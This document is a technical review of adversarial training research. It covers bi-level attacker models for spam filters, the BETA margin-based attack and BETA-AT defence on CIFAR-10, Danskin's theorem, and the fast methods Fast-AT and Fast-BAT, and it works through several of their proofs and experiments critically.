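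It is also doubtful that this attacker wants something different from a min-max attacker. If the filter gives a spam email a probability p of being spam, the defender's loss is −log p and the attacker's is −log(1 − p). Lowering p always reduces the attacker's loss and raises the defender's. With no limit on the settings, the ideal attack puts every word with a negative weight into every email and leaves out every word with a positive weight. This lowers p as far as possible for all the emails at once, so it is also the defender's worst case. The paper's proof that several replies can be equally good relies on two settings that generate the same email, so the tie doesn't matter to the defender.

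The solver may not find this ideal attack, and the results depended heavily on where it started. Starting the attacker from the word frequencies of a random sample of real training texts gave the most consistent results. This choice probably partly makes up for the missing penalty for rewriting, by keeping the generated emails close to real ones.

### Limiting how far an email can move

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) made the restriction explicit in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*. Their attacker starts with real texts that BERT, a Google language model, has converted into vectors. The attacker may alter each vector as long as its cosine similarity to the original stays above a threshold. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way, and a threshold of 0.9 allows a turn of up to about 26 degrees.

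They illustrated the need to limit how far an attacker can change an email with a spam message warning that the reader's account has been compromised. Changing the wording to "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it" fooled a simple filter. The reworded email had a similarity of 0.992 to the original and an attack loss of 0.869. A string of meaningless letters had a similarity of only 0.735 but a lower attack loss of 0.443, so an unrestricted attacker would prefer it, even though it would earn a real spammer nothing. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules out the meaningless string.

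The 2011 method can't use this limit, because its solution depends on a unique best reply and a convex measure of distance. Benfield and colleagues extended the 2024 conditions to include the limit and solved them with a version of the same algorithm. Their classifiers with and without the limit both beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year on emails and reviews. The best result with the limit was only slightly better than the best without it, but results with the limit were much more consistent over 100 random starting points. The 2011 model did worse than both on emails in every year except 2006, and often failed to beat logistic regression on reviews. These comparisons use the best settings for each test year, which again a defender could not have known in advance.

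This attacker also uses the reversed label, and each text has its own limit, so lowering the attack loss on a text as far as its limit allows also raises the defender's loss on that text as far as possible. If the solver found exact solutions, the method would be min-max training with an unusual perturbation set. The gain in consistency is therefore evidence for restricting what the attacker can do rather than for giving it a different aim.

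The restriction has a gap because cosine similarity ignores length. An attacker who can turn a vector just past the filter's decision boundary can then lengthen it to lower its score indefinitely, without reducing the similarity any further.

### Learning the attacker's costs

A defender who models the attacker must choose a penalty for rewriting or a similarity threshold. Benfield and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by comparing texts before and after an attacker altered them, but acknowledge that defenders rarely have both versions. They tried several thresholds instead. Brückner and Scheffer chose their penalty by cross-validation, which trains on part of the old data and tests on the rest. None of those emails was written in response to the new filter, so cross-validation finds the penalty that best fits past emails, which may not match how much rewriting would actually deter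 spammers.

The thresholds that worked best don't seem to describe real spammers either. The 2025 comparison over random starting points used 0.999, which allows a turn of less than 3 degrees. That would rule out the reworded account warning, whose similarity was 0.992. The figures are not strictly comparable, though, because the example used shorter vectors than the experiments. The threshold may work mainly as a general control on how much adversarial training changes the filter.

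A wrong guess about the threshold did little harm in these experiments. Of the three thresholds tested, 0.9 gave the attacker the most freedom and had the lowest median scores. Benfield and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the median scores and those of ordinary logistic regression across the test years. It was 0.0203 at a threshold of 0.9, 0.0196 at 0.99 and 0.0137 at 0.999, so even at 0.9 no single year's score differed by more than about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm was small partly because the whole method had a small effect from a typical starting point.

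The best guess also varied from year to year. Letting the attacker alter ten texts gave the best results in 2001 and 2006, but the worst in 2002 and 2003. In the 2024 email experiment, the largest amount of generated spam, 25% of the spam in the training set, gave the worst results in every year except 2003. Overestimating the attacker therefore made results worse, but a defender would have struggled to know in advance which guesses were too high.

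Even the attacker's aim can be hard to write down. *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (Zheng and Li, 2025) studies attacks on convex clustering. This method gives each data point a centre, pulls the centres together, and groups points whose centres coincide. The attacker is at the upper level here because it alters the data before the algorithm groups the points. One of the paper's models maximises the disruption within a limit on how much the data can change, and the other finds the smallest change that causes a given disruption.

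Zheng and Li measured disruption by counting the pairs of points that the attack had newly grouped together or separated, with each pair counting twice. This measure can give odd results. If five points form groups of four and one, moving two points into the smaller group scores 12, and so does moving three. In a test on 100 flower measurements, they shifted five of them by the same amount, up to 7 in either direction. The most disruptive shift was −6.45, not the largest one tested. Zheng and Li did not train a defence, so their results don't show whether modelling the attacker's aim makes a model more robust.

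### Scaling to deep networks

The filters in the 2011, 2024 and 2025 papers all compute a weighted sum of features, and their solution methods take advantage of this. In the 2011 model, every email moves along the same direction, w, because a given change in features has the same effect on the score everywhere. In a deep network, the direction that lowers the score changes with the input, so the defender has no simple formula for the attacker's best reply and has to search for it, as PGD does.

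The later methods don't need such a formula, but they do need second derivatives of both objectives. With 1,000 words, each step of the 2024 algorithm solves a linear system whose matrix has about 9 million entries. For a network with ten million parameters, the matrix would have at least 100 trillion entries. In 2025, Benfield and colleagues left out the last two years of Amazon reviews because of limited computing power, even though they were using linear classifiers.

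The 2025 experiments use a deep network, BERT, to produce the vectors, but the defender trains only a linear classifier on them. The attacker alters the vectors directly, whereas a real spammer has to write an email, and there may be no email that produces the altered vector.

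## The case for separate objectives: error against loss

Robey and colleagues also give the attacker a separate objective, but for a reason that applies directly to deep networks and doesn't depend on spammers' profits. Their attacker and defender have exactly opposite aims, and their objectives differ only because neither can optimise the classification error directly. They argue that cross-entropy is a sound replacement for that error when the defender minimises it, but not when the attacker maximises it.

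### Why an upper bound fails the attacker

Cross-entropy divided by 0.69 is an upper bound on the classification error, so a defender who lowers it limits the error too. An attacker who raises it may not increase the error, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the right class a probability of 0.11 and spreads the other 0.89 evenly over the nine wrong classes. The second gives the right class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51.

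| | Right class | Likeliest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Largest negative margin | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First perturbation | 0.11 | 0.099 | 2.21 | −0.11 | Right |
| Second perturbation | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.04 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation and fails, although the second would have worked. A better search would not help, because the first perturbation has the higher cross-entropy.

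The negative margin ranks the two perturbations correctly. For a wrong class j, it is

$$M_j(\delta) = z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta) = \log\frac{p_j}{p_y},$$

which is positive exactly when the wrong class outscores the right one. Robey and colleagues therefore let the defender keep cross-entropy and have the attacker maximise the largest negative margin:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}}\; \max_{j \neq y} M_j(\delta).$$

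Two criticisms of standard adversarial training support using separate objectives. Attacks that maximise cross-entropy can miss adversarial examples, so evaluations that rely on them can overestimate robustness. Training on the images these attacks produce also doesn't guarantee robustness, because the model may already classify those images correctly.

### How far cross-entropy can mislead

When a model with K classes answers correctly, its cross-entropy is at most log K, because the right class has the highest of the K probabilities, which must be at least 1/K. Robey and colleagues write that the cross-entropy can be "arbitrarily large" while the model still answers correctly, but this is false for a fixed number of classes. The limit is 2.30 with ten classes, 4.61 with a hundred and 6.91 with a thousand. An attacker who pushes the loss to 2.4 on a ten-class problem has therefore certainly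 caused an error. If the exact maximum loss is below 0.69, no perturbation in the set causes an error. Cross-entropy can mislead an attacker only between 0.69 and log K.

The argument that the gap is unlimited depends on increasing the number of classes, K. *A message to the AC*, an unsigned draft of what appear to be the authors' replies to conference reviewers, gives a version of the ten-class example in which the right class keeps a probability slightly above 1/K, so the loss tends to infinity as K does.

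With two classes the problem disappears, because there is only one wrong class and the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^M), which rises whenever the margin M rises. The same perturbation maximises both, so with an exact solver, the new method and min-max training would be identical.

For more classes, a short calculation limits the damage. The cross-entropy is

$$\ell(\delta) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{M_j(\delta)}\Big).$$

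Write M(δ) for the largest of the K − 1 margins. The sum is at least $e^{M(\delta)}$ and at most K − 1 times that, so

$$M(\delta) \;\le\; \log\big(e^{\ell(\delta)} - 1\big) \;\le\; M(\delta) + \log(K-1).$$

The middle expression increases with the cross-entropy, so the same perturbation maximises both. The margin at that perturbation is therefore at most log(K − 1) below the best available margin, which is 2.20 for ten classes. With ten classes, an exact cross-entropy attack can miss an adversarial example only if the best attack makes no wrong class more than nine times as probable as the right one. Many misses are still possible within that limit, and with a hundred classes the factor is 99.

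Robey and colleagues also construct a complete example in which the miss occurs. An input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the three classes have scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. At the input (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It lowers the right class's score to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0, so the model still answers correctly. Maximising the third class's margin instead gives (0.57, 0.57), where the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, and the model answers incorrectly. The cross-entropy is about 0.97 at the first point and 0.92 at the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy leaves the two wrong classes tied and fails, although maximising the margin of either one would have succeeded.

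The example depends on the scale of the scores. If we double all of them, the model makes the same decisions, but cross-entropy is now highest at about (0.48, 0.64) and its mirror image, both of which cause an error. With larger scores, one wrong class can dominate the sum in the formula, which brings the two objectives closer together.

In the AutoAttack evidence, cross-entropy attacks failed most dramatically on models whose large scores made the gradient vanish, so PGD never got near the maximum. This difficulty in maximising cross-entropy would exist even if the maximum were always an adversarial example. On the plain min-max network of Mądry and colleagues, where the gradients were usable, changing the loss lowered measured accuracy by only half a percentage point.

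*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Poorya Mianjy and Raman Arora, 2024) addresses the climbing problem, concentrating on two classes. Its attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy. Reflecting log(1 + e^M) through the origin gives −log(1 + e^(−M)), which never exceeds zero and so is a lower bound on the classification error. Both functions increase with M, so they have the same maximiser. When the model is confidently right and M is very negative, however, the original's slope is close to 0 and the reflection's is close to 1. An attacker whose steps are proportional to the gradient therefore moves steadily on the reflection but barely moves on the original. Robey and colleagues credit the method with improved robustness and with convergence guarantees, which their own method lacks. For an attack like PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, the two losses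 give the same steps unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

### The margin and the error share a worst case

Robey and colleagues' central theoretical result, Proposition 1, is that an attacker who exactly maximises the largest negative margin also maximises the classification error. Let j\* and δ\* be the wrong class and the perturbation that give the highest negative margin, M\*.

If M\* is positive, class j\* outscores the correct class on the image x + δ\*, so the model misclassifies it. The error on one image cannot exceed 1, so no other perturbation can produce a higher error.

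If M\* is negative, every wrong class scores below the right class for every perturbation in the set. The error is therefore 0 whichever perturbation the attacker chooses, so δ\* is as good a choice as any other.

The proposition counts M\* = 0 as a case with no adversarial example, but the published proof leaves it out. A wrong class ties with the right one there. The result holds if ties go to the right class. It can fail if the software breaks ties by the order of the classes, since then one tied perturbation may cause an error and another may not. Exact ties should be rare enough in practice that this hardly matters.

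Together, the proposition and the upper bound give the defender a guarantee. Cross-entropy at δ\*, divided by 0.69, bounds the error at δ\*, which is the worst-case error for the whole perturbation set. The maximum cross-entropy bounds the worst-case error in the same way, so the complaint that min-max training guarantees nothing for the defender is too strong. The new bound is tighter, however. In the ten-class example, the defender trains on a loss of 0.71 and a min-max defender would train on 2.21, although the worst case is a single error for both.

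However, the tighter bound limits only how often any attacker in the set can cause an error, not how far an attacker can raise the cross-entropy. A hospital that uses the model's probabilities to decide which scans need a second opinion might care about the first perturbation in the table, which leaves the prediction correct but with a probability of only 0.11.

All of this assumes an exact maximum, which can't be computed for deep networks. *A message to the AC* accepts this objection from a reviewer, but replies that nobody can solve the cross-entropy problem exactly either, that PGD and its best-known successors don't guarantee an exact solution, and that the paper's claim is about which problem to solve. It adds that if an adversarial example exists, the margin objective always ranks it above a harmless perturbation, while cross-entropy may not.

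That is a good reason to prefer the margin when the two searches are equally good, but it doesn't settle which objective a gradient method will maximise better on a real network. A positive margin shows that a perturbation causes an error, even if the margin isn't the maximum, but finding only negative margins doesn't show that no such perturbation exists. A PGD attacker can reduce the disadvantage of cross-entropy by checking the model's prediction at every step and keeping any perturbation that causes an error.

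### BETA and BETA-AT

Robey and colleagues turn the margin problem into an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack". They search for the best perturbation for each wrong class separately, so they don't have to differentiate through the choice of class. For one image, the attack works as follows.

1. For each wrong class j, pick a random starting perturbation inside the set.
2. Compute the gradient of $M_j$ with respect to the pixels, holding the model fixed.
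3. Take a step that raises $M_j$, using any standard optimiser, and return the result to the perturbation set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times for every wrong class.
5. Compare the final margins and keep the perturbation with the largest.

The gradient in step 2 is $\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$. Unlike the gradient of cross-entropy, it contains no probabilities, so it doesn't vanish when the model is very confident.

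BETA-AT follows the training method of Mądry and colleagues but replaces PGD with BETA. The defender still ends each round with a gradient step that lowers the cross-entropy on the altered image.

The published algorithm treats the perturbation as a constant in that last step, so it omits the implicit gradient, which accounts for how the attacker's best perturbation changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem can justify this omission only when the attacker maximises the defender's own loss. BETA-AT therefore solves the bi-level problem only approximately, even if its attack is perfect. The paper links to no code, so the published algorithm is the best evidence of what the experiments did.

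The separate searches take a lot of computation. With K classes and T steps, each image needs (K − 1)T gradient computations for the attack and one for the update. Ten classes and ten steps need 91, compared with 11 for training with ten-step PGD. With the same number of steps, a hundred classes would need 991 and a thousand would need 9,991. For ten classes, the nine searches can run side by side on suitable hardware, so training time may increase less than computation. Robey and colleagues call the method "significantly more resource intensive" than PGD, while the draft replies describe only slightly longer passes through the data.

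Most of this work leaves no trace in the model, because the defender trains on one perturbation and throws the other eight away. Robey and colleagues suggest a smooth version that trains on all nine, weighting each in proportion to $e^{\mu M_j}$, where a larger μ concentrates the weight on the most harmful. The paper's results tables don't include it. They derive the weights by replacing the largest margin with

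$$\frac{1}{\mu}\log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\mu M_j},$$

and describe this as a lower bound that keeps the attacker's guarantee. It is actually an upper bound, since the sum contains the largest term and several other positive ones. With μ = 1 and one perturbation shared by all the classes, it equals $\log(e^{\ell} - 1)$, so maximising it is the same as maximising cross-entropy. As μ grows, it approaches the largest margin. The two attack objectives are therefore members of one family, and what separates them is how much weight the runner-up classes get. The smooth algorithm itself still searches for each class separately, so the slip affects the justification for its weights more than its attacks.

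BETA also had a close predecessor in the multi-targeted attack that Sven Gowal and colleagues proposed in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). They found that attacking the classes one by one tends to give more accurate estimates of robustness. According to Robey and colleagues, the earlier paper's theory covers only linear functions, and its experiments don't use the attack for training. Their Proposition 1 covers any function. In their draft replies, they agree with a reviewer that margin-based attacks are not new and say their contribution is the training method.

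### BETA as a test of other people's models

Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine CIFAR-10 models from the top of RobustBench, at the usual budget of 8/255. They ran it for 30 steps with one random start for each class, using RMSprop, an off-the-shelf optimiser. Under AutoAttack, the models' robust accuracy ranged from 63.35% to 70.69%. BETA's results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 points, or at most 17 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. BETA was also 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average.

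This is a strong result for such a simple attack, but it provides little evidence for choosing between error and loss. AutoAttack already contains a targeted version of Auto-PGD, which attacks wrong classes one at a time and maximises a rescaled margin. Robey and colleagues ran that attack alone, also with 30 steps and one start. It equalled BETA on one model and beat it on the other eight, and its results were 0.01 to 0.15 points from those of the full AutoAttack. Measuring the benefit of the margin would require a cross-entropy attack with the same number of steps and searches, which the comparison lacks.

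A second experiment does include cross-entropy attacks. The best network from ordinary PGD training kept 45.91% accuracy under forty steps of PGD and 43.64% under ten steps of BETA. The gap was larger, about 3.5 points, on networks from two other training methods. However, BETA used 90 gradient computations per image to PGD's 40, and nine starting points instead of one. PGD was also the slightly stronger attack on the PGD-trained network at the end of its training, where it left 39.45% accuracy and BETA left 40.21%.

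### BETA-AT as a defence

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10. They compared BETA-AT with PGD training and two methods derived from it, TRADES and MART. TRADES penalises the model for changing its predictions when the attacker alters an image, and MART gives extra weight to images that the model misclassifies. PGD training, TRADES and MART each used ten attack steps.

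They were especially interested in robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. With PGD training, robust test accuracy jumped when they lowered the learning rate at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then declined. With BETA-AT, it stayed close to its peak.

The table gives two figures for each test. The first is for the best saved copy of the network, chosen on held-out images, and the second is for the network at the end of training. The number after BETA-AT is the number of attack steps during training.

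| Training method | No attack | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71 / 83.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 43.64 / 40.21 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.76 / 42.92 | 44.31 / 40.97 | 43.34 / 41.33 |
| MART | 78.80 / 77.20 | 48.41 / 41.55 | 44.81 / 41.22 | 45.00 / 42.90 |
| BETA-AT, 5 | 87.02 / 86.67 | 43.94 / 42.56 | 42.62 / 42.61 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.54 / 44.36 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
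| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 46.91 / 45.90 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

With ten steps, the best BETA-AT network has 44.32% accuracy under Auto-PGD, almost the same as the best PGD network's 44.36%. The BETA-AT network's standard accuracy is 1.66 points higher. At the end of training, accuracy under Auto-PGD is 44.12% for BETA-AT and 42.62% for PGD.

That lead of 1.5 points probably understates the difference. Auto-PGD should be the stronger attack, but it left the final PGD network with an accuracy 3.17 points higher than ordinary PGD did. Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the lowest figure for each network is the most informative. On those figures, the PGD network fell from 43.64% to 39.45% between its best and final copies, while the BETA-AT network fell only from 44.32% to 44.12%. The gap between the final copies is therefore 4.67 points.

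BETA-AT's clearest advantage is that it doesn't deteriorate during training. A developer who saves copies during PGD training and keeps the best one gets most of that benefit for a ninth of the attack computation. *A message to the AC* replies that choosing the best copy requires held-out images, which a developer may not have, and that a correct formulation shouldn't need this precaution. CIFAR-10 developers can easily spare a few images, but the second reply has some force if the formulation is what prevents the decline.

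BETA-AT changes both the attacker's objective and the amount of search, because it runs nine searches for every image and keeps the most harmful result. The draft replies assume that only the objective changes when they claim that it must be the cause of robust overfitting. Other researchers explain robust overfitting without reference to the attack objective.

More attack steps made BETA-AT networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. Going from 5 steps to 20 raised the best network's accuracy under Auto-PGD from 41.44% to 45.27% and lowered its standard accuracy from 87.02% to 82.11%. The 20-step network narrowly beat MART's 45.00% but required 181 gradient computations per image.

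Small differences in this table deserve little trust, because the results have no error bars and the experiments cover one dataset and one architecture. Reviewers objected to both limitations. The writers of the draft replied that the best-known papers in the field also omit error bars and often use small datasets. That may be a fair defence against rejection, but we still don't know whether a second training run would reverse a difference of 0.04 points. The lack of a visible decline under BETA-AT is less likely to be due to chance, since it holds for all three numbers of steps.

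### Does cross-entropy suit the defender?

Robey and colleagues accept cross-entropy for the defender because of results about ordinary classification. A surrogate loss is calibrated if minimising it at each input also minimises the classification error there. Calibration is harder to achieve when an attacker can alter the input.

Suppose an image is equally likely to be labelled "cat" or "dog", and a two-class model gives it one score, s, positive for cat and negative for dog. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−s)) for a cat and log(1 + e^s) for a dog. Model A scores some images in the perturbation set at 0.01 and others at −0.01. Whichever label is correct, the attacker can choose an image whose score has the wrong sign, so the error under attack is 100% and the cross-entropy is about 0.70. Model B scores every image in the set at 1, so it is right for cats and wrong for dogs whatever the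 attacker does. Its error is 50%, but its average cross-entropy is about 0.81. A defender who minimises cross-entropy would therefore choose model A, which has twice the error.

Giving the attacker a separate objective doesn't help here. With only two classes, the margin and cross-entropy have the same maximiser, so BETA-AT would rank the models in the same wrong order. The cause is the convexity of the defender's cross-entropy loss. A score near zero gives a lower average loss than a confident score for either label, but it also gives the prediction that an attacker can flip most easily.

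In their survey of this theory, Robey and colleagues report that Bao and colleagues (2020) and Meunier and colleagues (2022) claimed that no convex surrogate is calibrated for linear models under attack, but that some non-convex ones can be. Awasthi and colleagues (2021) disputed the claim and extended the analysis beyond linear models. Robey and colleagues leave a calibration analysis of BETA to future work.

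Few photographs are as ambiguous as the one in the example, so the problem may be minor on CIFAR-10. Still, it qualifies the claim that cross-entropy is "guarantee-preserving" for the defender. The upper bound holds for both models, but at losses of 0.70 and 0.81 it allows 100% error for each, so the defender can't use it to tell which is safer.

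## The case for differentiating through the attack

BETA-AT's update leaves out the implicit gradient, which describes how the attacker's best perturbation shifts when the parameters change. A bi-level method can include it by differentiating through the attack. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to build Fast-BAT, a fast training method, and reported that it produces more robust models than other fast methods. It is harder to establish how much of that gain comes from the differentiation.

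### The defender's full gradient

Let L(θ) be the training loss on the perturbed image, leaving x and y out of the notation. The parameters affect it directly, and also through the attacker's choice δ\*(θ). By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \nabla_{\theta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta^*) + \Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta^*).$$

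The direct term is how the loss changes with the model's parameters when the perturbation is held fixed. The second term multiplies the implicit gradient, which is how the perturbation changes with those parameters, by the loss's sensitivity to each pixel's perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the direct term.

Leaving out the second term can make the defender change the parameters in the wrong direction. Suppose a model has one parameter, the defender's loss is 1 + θ + δ, and the attacker, pursuing its own goal, chooses δ = −2θ. At θ = 0.1 the loss is 0.9. With the perturbation held fixed, lowering θ appears to reduce the loss, but when θ falls to 0 the attacker changes δ to 0 and the loss rises to 1. The direct term is 1 and the second term is −2, so the true slope is −1 and the defender should raise θ.

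The second term vanishes when the attacker shares the defender's loss and maximises it exactly. If a pixel's perturbation lies strictly inside the limit, the loss must have zero slope in that pixel, because otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by changing the perturbation slightly. If the perturbation is on the limit and the loss still rises outwards, a small change in the parameters leaves the perturbation there, so its derivative with respect to the parameters is zero. One of the term's two factors is therefore zero for every pixel.

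Zhang and colleagues disagree in an appendix, writing that the term "cannot be omitted in general" once the attacker has limits. Their own equations imply the opposite when the attack and defence share an objective. In those equations, the attack objective at an exact solution slopes only in directions that the limits block, and δ\* doesn't move in those directions, so the product of the two is zero.

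The second term remains if either condition fails. With separate objectives, the attack objective has zero slope with respect to a pixel inside the limit, but the training loss may have a steep one. With a shared objective and an inexact attack, a pixel can stop inside the limit before the loss has levelled off. Fast methods allow the attacker only a step or two, so they are a natural place to use the implicit gradient.

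### Danskin's theorem and its correction

The pixel argument assumes that the best perturbation changes smoothly with the parameters. Danskin's theorem gives a result for exact maxima without that assumption. Let f(θ) be the maximum of a function Φ(θ, δ) over a closed and bounded set of perturbations, and let S(θ) contain every perturbation that reaches it. If Φ and its gradient in θ are continuous, the rate at which f changes in a direction d is

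$$D_d f(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S(\theta)} \; d \cdot \nabla_{\theta}\Phi(\theta,\delta).$$

When only one perturbation reaches the maximum, the gradient of f is the gradient of Φ at that perturbation, which is the direct term. This justifies the usual update for an exact zero-sum attack.

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in an appendix. They claimed that the negative gradient at any one maximiser, if it isn't zero, is a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false when several perturbations tie. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a short counterexample:

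$$f(\theta) = \max_{-1 \le \delta \le 1} \theta\delta = |\theta|.$$

At θ = 0, every δ gives the same value. If the attacker returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the defender lowers θ, even though moving θ in either direction increases |θ|.

The defender is already at the minimum in that example, so no direction would have lowered the worst-case loss. Elsewhere, such a direction can exist even when stepping against the gradient for one of the tied perturbations fails. Suppose two perturbations tie for the worst loss, and their gradients with respect to two parameters are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step of size t against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5t but raises the second by t, so the worst-case loss goes up. Averaging the gradients with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 gives (0, 1), and a step against that lowers both losses by t.

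Latorre and colleagues turned this into a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, DDi computes several adversarial examples for an input and finds the best weighted combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. However, PGD still did better on networks that combine ReLU activations and batch normalisation, both very common components, and they write that current theory can't explain why.

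Cevher concedes in a lecture that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice. One possible reason is that training repeats the attack every round. If PGD finds the first perturbation in one round and the second in the next, the two steps in the example add up to (−1, −2), which lowers both losses. The correction matters for the theory of min-max training but is little reason to abandon the usual update.

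In practice, PGD may not find a maximum at all. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, but says that training still works well against the kind of perturbation used. Mądry and colleagues dealt with the problem by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which PGD's result is the maximum, but this protects only against attackers who stay in that region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a perturbation far from the best can give the defender a misleading gradient. This risk is greatest with one-step attacks.

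### Fast-AT and catastrophic overfitting

Fast-AT, which Wong, Rice and Kolter published in 2020, replaces multi-step PGD with a single step from a random start. The step size is usually 1.25 times the perturbation budget, or 10/255 for a budget of 8/255. Each batch needs two gradient computations, compared with eight for seven-step PGD.

A single-step attack treats the slope of the loss at the starting point as constant across the whole perturbation set. In catastrophic overfitting, the model's loss surface becomes so curved during training that this approximation fails. The attack then finds harmless perturbations, so the training loss looks low even though the model doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

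Robey and colleagues trained a network with the fast gradient sign method. The best saved copy classified 42.64% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under ten steps of PGD, but the final copy classified only 1.49% correctly. The final copy scored 94.22% under the one-step attack used in training, compared with 75.43% on clean images. A developer who tested only with that attack would have thought the network was highly robust.

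In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed gradient alignment as a remedy, which penalises the model when the loss gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. This keeps one-step attacks accurate but slows training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it also lowered standard accuracy from 82.39% to 79.71% at the usual budget of 8/255.

Even one extra attack step can help. Zhang and colleagues found that Fast-AT collapsed at budgets above 8/255 unless they stopped training early, while two-step PGD resisted the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found two-step PGD less reliable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to starting each attack at a random point, which the earlier experiments did not do.

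### From Fast-AT to Fast-BAT

Zhang and colleagues began by asking which lower-level problem Fast-AT solves exactly. Their answer replaces the attack objective with a straight-line approximation around a point z, uses only the signs of its slopes, and adds a penalty for moving away from z:

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; (\delta - z)^{\top}\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta - z\|^2.$$

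The problem can be solved separately for each pixel. If s is the sign of the pixel's slope, setting the derivative to zero gives s + λ(δ − z) = 0, so δ = z − s/λ. If this value is outside the limit, the projection brings it back to the limit. This is Fast-AT's attack when z is random, the attack objective is minus the training loss, and 1/λ is the step size.

This reading also explains why Fast-AT has no second term. A sign stays constant under almost every small change in the parameters, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. When a sign does flip, the perturbation jumps in a way that no gradient can capture.

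Fast-BAT keeps the quadratic penalty but replaces the sign with the gradient itself. The attack still has a closed form:

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \Pi_{\mathcal{C}}\Big(z - \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,z)\Big).$$

Pixels with steeper slopes now move further, and the distance changes gradually with the parameters.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the implicit gradient from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of a problem with constraints. For this attack, they say that each pixel's perturbation is either on the limit or at a point where the lower-level objective is flat. A pixel on the limit has a derivative of zero. A pixel inside it satisfies a(θ) + λ(δ − z) = 0, where a(θ) is the slope of the attack objective. Differentiating gives −1/λ times the derivative of a(θ). For all pixels together,

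$$\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\top} = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla_{\theta\delta}\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta^*)\, H_{\mathcal{C}},$$

where $\nabla_{\theta\delta}$ denotes the mixed second derivatives, and the diagonal matrix $H_{\mathcal{C}}$ has a 1 for each pixel inside the limit and a 0 for each pixel on it.

The paper's general formula also includes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and requires inverting a matrix. Zhang and colleagues set the attack objective's Hessian to zero because networks with ReLU activations are close to linear in small regions. The straight-line problem doesn't need this assumption, since its only curvature comes from the penalty. The assumption matters because the published update evaluates the mixed derivatives at δ\*, while differentiating the closed form gives them at z. The two agree if the loss has no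 curvature in the pixels.

Putting the implicit gradient into the full gradient gives Fast-BAT's update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_1 \nabla_{\theta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}} + \frac{\alpha_2}{\lambda}\,\nabla_{\theta\delta}\,\ell_{\text{atk}}\, H_{\mathcal{C}}\, \nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}},$$

with every derivative taken at δ\*. The software never has to store the huge matrix of mixed derivatives. It can compute the product with a vector by differentiating a single number a second time.

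### One pixel, and the weight of the second term

At a budget of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues set λ to 255/5000, or 0.051. A pixel then moves by 5,000 times its slope, in 8-bit steps. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the training loss and starts with a perturbation of 2 steps. If the slope is 0.0008, the perturbation grows by 4 steps to 6, which is within the limit. If the slope is 0.002, it would grow by 10 steps to 12, so the projection returns it to 8. Fast-AT would move the perturbation 10 steps before projection in both cases.

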